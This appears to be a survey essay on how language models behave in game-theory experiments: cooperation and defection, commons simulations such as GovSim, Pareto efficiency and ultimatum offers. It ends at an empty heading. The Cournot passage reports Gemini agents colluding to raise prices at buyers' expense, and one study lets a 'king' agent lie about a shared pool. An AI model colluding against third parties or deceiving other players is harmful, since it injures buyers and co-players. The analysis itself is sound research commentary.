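Tewolde and colleagues had six models play the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash (counted twice, with reasoning on and off), the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. All except the non-reasoning Gemini were also told to think step by step. Every model played every other model and itself. The one-round games serve as a baseline for versions with added rules that encourage cooperation. The prompt for each game begins with the instruction that "your objective is to maximize your total points".

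The five newer models almost always defected in all four games, and in most cases they defected every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80% of the time.

The average payoffs fit this description. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperative choice adds 1 point to the pair's total, so the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative choices. The six models averaged 1.10 points, so about 10% of their choices were cooperative. If GPT-4o made all of these, it cooperated a little under 60% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points, although defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. The other five models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

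The researchers also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that score better. GPT-4o disappeared from the population, and the average payoff across the four games fell from 0.07 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation.

At least some of GPT-4o's cooperation was a mistake rather than generosity. In some of its answers, GPT-4o recognised that one action was dominant and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Being unpredictable helps in matching pennies or poker, but it doesn't help when one action is best whatever the other player does.

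People cooperate more than dominance predicts. Affonso takes the human cooperation rate of about 37% from Mengel's 2018 meta-study of one-round prisoner's dilemma experiments, and cites another meta-analysis which found that people contribute about 38% of what they hold in public goods games. The five newer models are far below these figures. But people in such experiments are free to care about the other player, while the prompt told the models what to care about. A fair comparison would give people and models the same instructions.

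### The case that reasoning reduces cooperation

Several researchers have argued that models become less cooperative as they get better at reasoning. A 2012 study found that people who decided faster were more likely to contribute to a public good. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, which takes its title from that study, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether language models show the same pattern.

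The researchers gave the models no goal. Their prompts describe the options and state that everything else, including future interaction, is uncertain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. The payoffs are 100 times those in Tewolde and colleagues' game. In the public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a pot, which is doubled and split equally. The researchers compared standard models with reasoning models from the same developer and ran each game 100 times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cooperated.

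| Standard model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The reasoning models also gave away less than the standard models when splitting 100 points with a partner who had no say. The difference in how often they paid to punish others varied by model family. When one player had taken points from another, o1 paid to punish the taker in 59% of runs and GPT-4o in 98%, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished takers more often than the standard versions.

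Reasoning models are trained differently from standard ones and also think for longer, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of thinking. Li and Shirado therefore also made GPT-4o reason before it answered. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to about 40% with five or six steps of reasoning, and to 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58%.

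They then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four, in all five possible mixtures, and had each group play ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran each mixture 100 times. The models did not know in advance that the game would be repeated, but after each round they saw how many others had contributed. Groups of four GPT-4o models cooperated almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of four o1 models cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. (These figures appear to be the group's combined gain over keeping everything, which can be at most 4,000.)

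In groups with two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, until the group settled below 50%. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions while making fewer of its own. But the more o1 agents a group contained, the less the group earned. Someone choosing a model for a mixed group would prefer o1, although everyone would do better in a group without it.

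Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every player joins one of two groups, then decides how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members share it equally. In one of the groups, members can then use another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the player punished. If nobody rewards or punishes, each player earns 52 tokens a round when everyone contributes everything and 40 when no one contributes.

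| Model | Tokens contributed, of 20 | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

All four standard models contributed more than any reasoning model. Llama contributed slightly more than the average of 18.3 tokens that people gave in the experiment this one imitates. The standard models almost never free-rode, whereas o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its choices. It also usually joined the group in which free-riders could not be punished.

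Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the standard models earned higher payoffs, but o3-mini at low effort and o1-preview both earned more than GPT-4o mini. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Its earnings still fell, as it relied more on punishment, which destroys four tokens for every one spent. At high effort it earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished. This trend is tentative because the researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort.

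Every model also had to write out its reasons for each decision, so the comparison is not between thinking and no thinking. The prompt sets no goal, but the record of past rounds includes the player's rank, which may have led some models to treat the game as a contest.

### Evidence that reasoning is not the cause

The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer results fit the argument less well. In the one-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected as consistently without reasoning as with it. Qwen3-30B, which they count as a non-reasoning model, also defected, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt told it to think step by step. They suggest that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. If so, reasoning could still be the original source of the defection, but switching it off would no longer restore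 cooperation.

These results are a limited test of reasoning, however, because standard models told to maximise points already defect nearly every time, so reasoning can hardly make them cooperate less. Affonso's prompts state no goal, which leaves more room for a difference, and three pairs of models can be compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% without and 26.5% with. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, cooperated somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. Similarly, in a comparison of 41 open models, thinking variants were no further from the best group outcome than standard ones.

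DeepSeek-V3's cooperation also depended heavily on the game. It cooperated in 3% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, 23% of their public goods games, and 31% of Affonso's ten-round games. In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, it contributed 72% of its tokens. Differences between set-ups can therefore be much larger than the difference between a standard model and its reasoning counterpart.

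Most of these results make sense if reasoning mainly helps a model pursue whatever goal it assumes it has. Li and Shirado describe a five-step chain of reasoning by GPT-4o that ends with ensuring its self-interest, which the prompt never mentioned. A model that adopts this goal and reasons well will defect in a single round, but the same goal can favour cooperation in a repeated game. There is therefore less reason to expect a drop in cooperation in Affonso's data.

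Two results fit less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in a single-round game after extended reasoning, perhaps because it interpreted the goal as something other than maximizing its own points. o1-mini free-rode even in a repeated game.

### Why Claude defects in one study and cooperates in another

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' baseline, but it cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's games. The set-ups differ in the number of rounds and the stated goal. Affonso's sample prompt announces ten rounds but states no goal, and there is no system prompt to supply one. Tewolde and colleagues' prompt describes one round and opens with an instruction to maximise points.

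Other results help to separate the two differences:

| | Told to maximise own points | No stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| **One round** | Claude Sonnet 4.5: close to 0% (Tewolde and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 96% to 100% (Li and Shirado) |
| **Repeated** | Average of six models: about 77% (Tewolde and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 69% (Affonso) |

The figure of 77% comes from a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The models and the instruction were the same as in the baseline, but the average payoff rose from 1.10 to 1.77 points. So the instruction to maximise points isn't enough to make models defect when the game is repeated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in a single round without a stated goal, but Li and Shirado's prompt left it uncertain whether the players would interact again, so the model may have cooperated partly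 in case more rounds followed. In their baseline, Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise points and described the game as a single round, which left little reason to cooperate.

The instruction may have a stronger effect when models answer without reasoning, which could be why it made Claude Sonnet 4 defect when Pal and colleagues asked for one-letter answers. A model that answers immediately may treat "maximise" as a cue to defect, while one that works through the payoffs can find that steady cooperation earns more. If so, reasoning would increase cooperation.

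The table combines different Claude versions and somewhat different games, so it can't show how much each factor contributes. Affonso's 69% is an average over ten games, some of which have no dominant action, such as the El Farol bar problem, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if not too many others go. Claude's partners also differed. In Affonso's study they were scripts, several of which reward cooperation, while in the baseline they were mostly models that defected. A cleaner test would use one Claude model in all four combinations, with the same game and partners.

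In Affonso's round-by-round figures, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in every game in round 1, in 61% of games in round 9 and in 32% in round 10. Much of the decline before the last round is probably a response to partners who defected, since Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 89% of the time after a partner had cooperated and only 9% after a partner had defected. But the sudden drop in round 10 suggests that it also takes into account that no rounds remain, even when it hasn't been told to maximise its points. The last round is the closest equivalent to a one-round game, so the human rate of 37% is better compared with 32% than with 69%.

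### Failure or obedience

In their baseline, Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, and in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game only defection does that. By that standard, the five newer models chose correctly, unlike GPT-4o. In the trust game and the traveller's dilemma, cooperating can score higher if the partner is likely to cooperate too, but it was unlikely to score higher here because five of the six models defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe the baseline results as a failure to cooperate and a safety concern. The results are good evidence that these models can find a dominant action and follow an instruction, but little evidence of whether they are inclined to cooperate when the choice is left to them.

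There is still cause for concern, because people will give their agents instructions like this one. If two users each tell an agent to get as much as it can, and both agents obey, each user gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would get if both agents cooperated, even though neither agent has malfunctioned. Making models more generous does not easily solve this, since a user whose agent cooperates while the others defect does worst of all and has a reason to switch agents. Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for rules under which self-interested agents would choose to cooperate.

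Another objection is that the dominance argument assumes that the two players choose independently. Two copies of one model with nearly identical prompts will tend to choose alike, so the likely outcomes are 2 points each or 1 point each. Some theorists argue that cooperating is then rational even for a selfish player. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning could change the conclusion and name cooperation based on similarity as a possible extension of their work. Their prompts mention only "another player", so the models had little reason to think about copies of themselves.

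Obedience can't explain the defections that Li and Shirado observed, since their prompts gave the models no goal. The o1 model was acting on a goal it had supplied itself when it cooperated in only 16% of prisoner's dilemmas, well below the human rate of 37%. A user who wanted an agent to behave like a typical person would have had reason to complain.

Tewolde and colleagues also found a weakness that obedience to the prompt doesn't explain. They gave the same six models a one-round stag hunt, in which hunting the stag together is an equilibrium and pays both players the most. The instruction to maximise points was unchanged, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly chose the safer action, and the six models averaged 3.7 points out of a possible 5. The safer action is sensible for a player who doubts that the other will hunt the stag, so the models may have lost points through distrust as much as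 through poor reasoning.

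## Pareto efficiency

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no other available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. In a stag hunt, the outcome where both players choose the safe action is not Pareto efficient, because both would get more by hunting the stag together. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a combination of actions *a* as Pareto efficient if there is no other combination *a*′ with *u*ᵢ(*a*′) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*) for every player *i* and *u*ⱼ(*a*′) > *u*ⱼ(*a*) for at least one player *j*.

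The test for Pareto efficiency compares an outcome with every other outcome, including those that require everyone to change strategy at once. The test for a Nash equilibrium considers only changes by one player at a time, so an outcome can pass either test and fail the other.

### Three efficient outcomes out of four

In the running prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection is inefficient:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Pareto efficient? | Total |
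|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | Yes | 4 |
| Only the second player defects | 0, 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Only the first player defects | 3, 0 | Yes | 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | No | 2 |

The two outcomes in which one player defects and the other cooperates are Pareto efficient because every other outcome gives the lone defector less than 3 points. Any change that helps the exploited player therefore hurts the exploiter. If one model exploited another in every round, every round would be Pareto efficient, though few people would call the result good cooperation.

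The *welfare optimum* is the outcome with the highest total payoff, which in this prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation. A welfare optimum is always Pareto efficient, since a change that helped someone and hurt no one would raise the total. The outcomes where only one player defects are also efficient, even though their totals are lower. Neither property depends on equality. Mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation but is inefficient, and both welfare optima in the Battle of the Sexes are unequal. In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, every outcome is efficient, so Pareto efficiency can't be used to distinguish good play from bad.

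Finding the welfare optimum also requires adding one player's points to another's, which Pareto efficiency does not. If we multiply the first player's payoffs in the table by ten, the same three outcomes are still efficient, but the highest total is now 30, when the first player exploits the second. This matters little in experiments, where everyone's points are in the same unit. It matters more for agents that work for different people, because there is no agreed way to compare those people's gains.

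In a repeated game, every round can be Pareto efficient while the total result is not. If two players take turns exploiting each other for two rounds, each round is efficient, but each player ends with 3 points when steady cooperation would have given each 4. The same thing happened in the experiment by Akata and colleagues when GPT-4 played the partner that defected once. One player exploited the other in every round, and the match ended 90 to 10. Two rounds of mutual cooperation and eight of GPT-4 exploiting its partner would have made it 96 to 16, which is better for both.

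### Measuring distance from the optimum

Many papers on language models use "Pareto optimum" to mean the welfare optimum. For instance, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande et al., 2026) studies dilemmas in which cooperation "yields the Pareto-optimal solution", as if there were only one. The slip is usually harmless, but it can mislead when a study scores models by their distance from the optimum.

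The largest such study is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), in which 41 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters play six group games. In the standard set-up, ten copies of a model play five rounds in two groups of five, and the researchers ran each game 50 times per model. The prompt gives the rules and payoffs but no goal. The researchers score each game from 0, which they call the Pareto optimum, to 1, the Nash equilibrium.

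In their common-pool game, ten players share 100 tokens and each takes between 0 and 10. The harness triples whatever is left and divides it equally. A player who takes *x* tokens therefore earns

*x* + 3 × (tokens left) ÷ 10.

Each token a player takes gives that player 1 point but lowers the payoff of all ten players, including the taker, by 0.3 points. The taker gains a net 0.7 points, so taking 10 tokens is the dominant action, but the group loses a net 2 points per token taken. Each player earns 10 points if everyone takes 10 tokens and 30 points if everyone takes none. With an average take of 4.5, the pool still holds 55 tokens and the average payoff is 4.5 + 16.5 = 21 points.

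Here is how several outcomes of this game compare. The last column assumes that the score rises in proportion to the average take.

| Tokens taken | Payoffs | Total | Pareto efficient? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 0 | 30 each | 300 | Yes | 0 |
| Everyone takes 1 | 28 each | 280 | No | 0.1 |
| One takes 10, nine take 0 | 37 for the taker, 27 for the rest | 280 | Yes | 0.1 |
| Three take 10, seven take 0 | 31 for the takers, 21 for the rest | 240 | Yes | 0.3 |
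| Everyone takes 10 | 10 each | 100 | No | 1 |

If three players take all they can while seven hold back, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because the takers would drop from 31 points to 30 if everyone stopped. With a fourth taker, each taker would earn 28, and everyone would gain by stopping. If all ten players take one token each, the outcome is not Pareto efficient, although they earn more in total and get a better score. The score therefore measures closeness to the welfare optimum rather than Pareto efficiency, and that is arguably the more useful thing to measure.

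### What the 41 models did

Kumar and colleagues count a result as near the optimum if it is within 20% of it. Models achieved this in only 0.5% of results in the common pool game, compared with 2.4% in the public goods game and 64% in the "weakest-link" game.

In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own. If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10. A player who then drops to 9 earns 2 × 9 − 9 = 9, so nobody gains by deviating. The welfare optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the only reason to choose less is the fear that someone else will. People do badly at this game, and their average effort usually falls to 3 or 4. Models seem to do much better at it than at the common-pool game, where the group can only do well if each player gives something up. This fits poorly with the idea that models are worst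 at coordination, although in the weakest-link game, unlike the Battle of the Sexes, all players prefer the same outcome.

I would not put too much weight on the 64%, however. -

The small models that the paper names put in efforts of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game and took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool. They chose numbers near the top of the range in both games, which is the best choice in weakest-link and the worst in the common pool. The larger models it names played the common pool much better, taking 4.1 to 5.3 tokens for an average payoff of about 19 to 22, but played weakest-link somewhat worse, with efforts of 6.1 to 9.5.

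The main measure for the weakest-link game is also average effort, which can hide large losses. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, but the nine players lose 10 points each. In the public goods game, the measure may make models look more selfish than they are. Players can put tokens into a pot for their own group or a pot for all ten players, and both kinds of contribution raise the total payoff. The measure counts only contributions to the group pot, so a token given to everyone looks the same as a token kept.

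Across the six games Kumar and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in a model's size brought the score 0.051 closer to the optimum according to the paper's text, or 0.058 according to its table. The effect is small on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because larger models do better in some games and worse in others. The choice of game mattered far more than model size. Asking models to think about what the other players believe and intend brought scores 0.035 closer to the optimum, while asking them to reason step by step made no difference. Scores were slightly worse when players could pay to punish those who took too much from the common pool. Kumar and colleagues also use the game results to predict how well teams of models write scientific reports.

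### Keeping a shared lake alive

A common pool that regrows makes the cost of inefficiency much larger, since whatever players take today is also missing tomorrow. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the standard simulation of this problem, GovSim (short for Governance of the Commons Simulation). In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons:

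1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch this month.
2. The agents see what everyone caught and discuss it in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.
4. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. Otherwise the next month begins, up to a maximum of twelve.

If five agents catch 10 tons each, they leave 50, which grow back to 100. They can do this every month and finish with 120 tons each. If they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 tons each. Collapse is therefore far from efficient and can leave all five agents worse off. Each agent is still tempted to overfish because it keeps all of any extra ton it catches, while all five share the loss of the offspring those fish would have produced.

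In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. Most never kept the resource going for all twelve months, and many exhausted it in the first. GPT-4o did best, with the resource surviving in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%, and a prompt asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. When the researchers added a greedy newcomer to an established group of GPT-4o agents, survival fell to 33%.

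Researchers have since built many variations on GovSim, and their survival rates are hard to compare. GPT-4o appears in three of them:

| Study | Set-up | GPT-4o groups whose resource survived |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Five agents, discussion, stock doubles, 12 rounds | 53% |
| Faulkner and colleagues, no leader | Eight agents, discussion, random regrowth, 6 rounds | 0% |
| Borah, equal agents | Four agents, no discussion, stock doubles, 12 rounds | 100% |

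The last row comes from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). Its agents also earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool each round, so restraint benefits them immediately as well as later. That may explain why GPT-5, o3 and several other models also kept the pool going in every run. Since a single model's results can differ this much, a higher survival rate in a newer study is not by itself evidence that models have improved.

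*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives the best evidence on newer models under conditions close to the original. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, fished in a lake of the usual size, but each agent needed 7 tons a round to stay in the game. The lake lasted all twelve rounds, with at least one agent left, in 72.5% of runs. When agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, this rose to 85%. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but with 40 runs per condition, that difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

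Laws did little when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28 tons, enough for four of the five agents. Every run without laws ended in starvation or collapse, as did 97.5% of runs with them. Expelling one agent early could save the other four. Pareto efficiency can rule out letting the lake collapse, but it can't determine which of the five to expel, because each choice has a different loser. The agents often proposed laws that would expel someone, but they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the victim.

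### Survival and efficiency

A resource can survive without its users doing well. If nobody fished a lake, the fish would survive but everyone would earn nothing. Faulkner and colleagues came close to this in some of their runs. They gave some agents personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive and let the rest elect one of them to set policy each round. In one mix with 20 GPT-4.1 agents, the resource survived 80% of the time, mainly because the altruistic candidates kept harvests very low. The group harvested only 117 units in total, compared with 100 for groups without leaders, which emptied the pool in the first round.

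On average, elections still increased survival time by 128.6% and the total harvest by 55.4% compared with having no leader. However, the leaderless groups also lacked agents prompted to care about the group, so the gains can't all be attributed to elections. With eight GPT-4o agents, a permanent "prosocial" leader produced a larger harvest than elected leaders (221 against 179) and a more equal split, while a permanent competitive leader did worse than no leader.

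In Borah's game, a group can get a perfect efficiency score and still be Pareto inefficient. The score, adapted from GovSim, reaches its maximum of 1 when agents take as much as the pool can sustain. This makes sense in GovSim, where agents earn only what they catch. In Borah's game, an agent earns a third of a point for each dollar it takes and a quarter of a point for each dollar that anyone leaves in the pool. Each agent therefore earns 5 + 15 = 20 points if all four take the sustainable $15 a round, but 30 if nobody takes anything. GPT-5 scored 1.00 for efficiency and earned 925 points in total, whereas GPT-4o scored 0.81 and earned 1,052.

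Borah's main finding is that unequal power undermines cooperation. One agent moves last, either as a "boss" with the same limit as the others or as a "king" who may take everything that is left. Averaged over eleven models, survival fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king, and 87.3% with a king who could also lie about the size of the pool. GPT-5 groups always survived with a boss and never with a king. The king usually earned less than it would have as an equal. GPT-4o mini groups with a king earned 42 points in total before the pool collapsed, while the same model's groups of equals earned 1,032, or about 258 per agent.

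Self-interest explains the inefficient outcome of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't explain inefficiency in every commons. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had four copies of a model share an energy reserve that refills over time. Each agent's goal was to keep its own electricity running, and the agents could not communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it refilled quickly enough to meet demand, and all drained it when it didn't. According to the paper's calculations, a planner acting for the whole group would have kept the reserve going, and so would purely selfish agents who gave enough weight to later rounds. The models' choices looked more like those of selfish agents who care too little about the future, and they undermined the goal the models had been given.

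Prompts can fix some of this. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B that could not communicate. With an ordinary prompt, the resource lasted an average of 26.5% of the rounds. Asking agents to predict what the others would do raised this only to 32.2%, perhaps because an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its own share first. A prompt that asked each agent to work out its role and whether the task called for dividing something up raised it to 85.2%, and the group's total catch rose from 155 to 400. This prompt also told agents to split a contested resource into separate shares, which is most of the solution. The model could evidently carry out a sustainable plan but rarely found one without help.

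### Efficient for whom?

So far, more efficiency has meant a better result for everyone affected. This is less clear in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), where copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played two market games and moved away from the Nash equilibrium towards the *Pareto front*, the set of all efficient outcomes.

In the first game, two agents bid for shares of a resource such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. The whole resource is worth 2 to each agent. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, get half the resource and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each but earn 0.9. The agents learned to lower their bids. In one run, an agent that had bid 0.1 against 0.2 earned 0.57 and decided to stay at 0.1, reasoning that the other agent would probably lower its bid to match.

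The prompt had strongly encouraged them to cooperate, though. Under the heading "Key Insight for Collaboration", it said that both agents would profit if they lowered their bids by the same factor. It then instructed them to signal with a low bid, match a low bid from the opponent and punish a high one. Agents told to consider only the current round went to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their earnings over many rounds, but given no strategy, changed their actions slowly, and their final actions depended on their initial ones. The experiment shows that Gemini can carry out a cooperative plan, but it is weak evidence that Gemini would come up with one on its own.

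The second game is a Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Yao and colleagues use the payoffs of two sellers with no costs and a market price of 15 minus total output. Both agents started at the Nash equilibrium of 5 units. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75, which maximises their combined profit. When the researchers made one agent overproduce, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the first backed down. Near the end of the game, the agents went back to selfish play.

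This is a nearly perfect score for cooperation between the two sellers, but like the profits in the price-setting experiments described earlier, it leaves out the buyers. The buyers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay. Under this price rule, that equals half the square of total output.

| | Output per seller | Price | Sellers' combined profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
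|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Sellers cooperate | 3.75 | 7.5 | 56.3 | 28.1 | 84.4 |

When the sellers cooperate, they gain about 6 points and the buyers lose about 22. Economists call this collusion, and competition law in many countries prohibits firms from agreeing to do it. The bidding game has the same problem. Lower bids create no value, because the resource is worth the same to both agents. They only move money to the bidders from the network's owner, whose income falls from 1 to 0.2.

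If buyers' payoffs count, Pareto efficiency no longer ranks either outcome in the table above the other. Moving from competition to collusion hurts the buyers, and moving back hurts the sellers, so both outcomes are efficient (leaving aside compensation between the two sides). Total welfare is higher under competition, which is the Nash equilibrium. An agent's distance from the Pareto front therefore depends on whose payoffs count, and in a market, leaving out the buyers can give harmful collusion a good score.

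One of the paper's less prominent findings may help prevent such collusion. When more than two agents played and each saw only the total of everyone's actions, they behaved erratically and did not reach the Pareto front. An agent can work out its own profit from the total, but it can't tell which agent has stopped colluding.

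## Subgame perfection

The benchmarks covered so far work best for games in which players choose at the same time. When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not want to carry out. In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, that rules out such equilibria.

### Empty threats

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder plans to refuse any offer below $5. The proposer then does best by offering exactly $5, because a lower offer earns nothing and a higher one leaves the proposer with less. The responder can't gain by changing the plan either, since refusing $5 would leave them with nothing. An even split is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but so are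 very uneven splits. If the responder plans to refuse anything below $9, the proposer does best by offering $9 and keeping $1.

Suppose the proposer offers $1 anyway. A responder who cares only about money will accept, because accepting earns $1 and refusing earns nothing. The threat to refuse is therefore *empty*. It can be part of a Nash equilibrium only because the proposer never makes the low offer, so the responder never has to carry out the threat.

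A *subgame* is the part of a game that starts at a point where everyone knows what has happened so far and includes everything that could follow. In the ultimatum game, each possible offer starts a subgame with a single decision. A set of strategies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that start at points the players have no chance of reaching (*Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, 2026).

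*Backward induction* finds these equilibria by settling the last decision first and working back to the start. The responder accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest one, which is $1 if offers must be in whole dollars. If the responder would also accept $0, the proposer offers that. Every accepted split is Pareto efficient because the players always share the same $10, and subgame perfection selects the most unequal of these splits.

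### Solving a prisoner's dilemma backwards

If two players play the running prisoner's dilemma for two rounds, the first round can end in four ways, and each of them starts a subgame that consists of the second round. Defecting is dominant in all four, since no later round could reward or punish anyone. Each player will therefore get 1 point in round 2 whatever happens in round 1. Adding that point to the first-round payoffs gives the totals for the whole game:

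| | Other cooperates in round 1 | Other defects in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate in round 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect in round 1** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting is still dominant, because adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change which move scores higher. Both players defect twice and finish with 2 points each, when they could have had 4.

The same argument works for any number of rounds. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves it for a game in which a donor can give up a payoff of *c* to help someone else. In the last round, helping earns the donor −*c* and not helping earns 0. In an earlier round, if everyone will defect in all later rounds whatever happens now, helping can't raise the donor's later payoffs, so the choice is again between −*c* and 0.

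A player cannot escape this logic by promising to cooperate in round 2 if the other cooperates in round 1. A partner who believed the promise would expect to earn 5 points by cooperating and then defecting, but only 4 by defecting twice. The promise is as empty as the responder's threat, however, because breaking it earns an extra point. The whole argument assumes that both players know which round is last and that the other cares only about points, and that each knows the other knows this.

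### What models offer

In the ultimatum game, people offer slightly more than 40% on average, and most often half, which is more than backward induction predicts. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models what they would do with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. As proposer, the model either decided for itself or advised a person, and the prompt described the other player as a person or another AI. As responder, the model stated the lowest share it would accept. Araujo and Uhlig asked each model each version of the question at least 50 times. The table gives averages over all versions.

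| Model | Share offered | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to subgame perfection in both roles. The others offered far more than the minimum, and two offered more than half. All of them offered more on average than they would have demanded themselves. Five of the six are open models small enough to run on a laptop, so the table provides little evidence about frontier models. In Affonso's ultimatum games, Claude models offered 40% to 50%, close to what people offer, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

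Averages hide large differences between versions of the question. According to the paper's regressions, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself with another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. The prompts state no goal, but someone who asks how much to propose presumably wants to keep some of the money, while a model has no obvious use for $10. The model may have inferred a different goal in each case. This can't fully explain every model's offers, however, since those of Gemma and Mistral hardly changed when they advised a person.

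The size of the sum should not matter to a player who reasons backwards, because the responder should accept the smallest amount whether the total is $10 or $10,000. It made no difference to GPT-5 mini's offers. For four of the other models, each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the offered share by 5 to 13 percentage points, and for Gemma it raised the share by 6. Araujo and Uhlig also report that models are usually more generous to people than to other AIs, which was true of four of the six. Gemma offered people about 24 points less than it offered AIs, and Llama 3.3 70B offered both about the same.

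### When generosity pays

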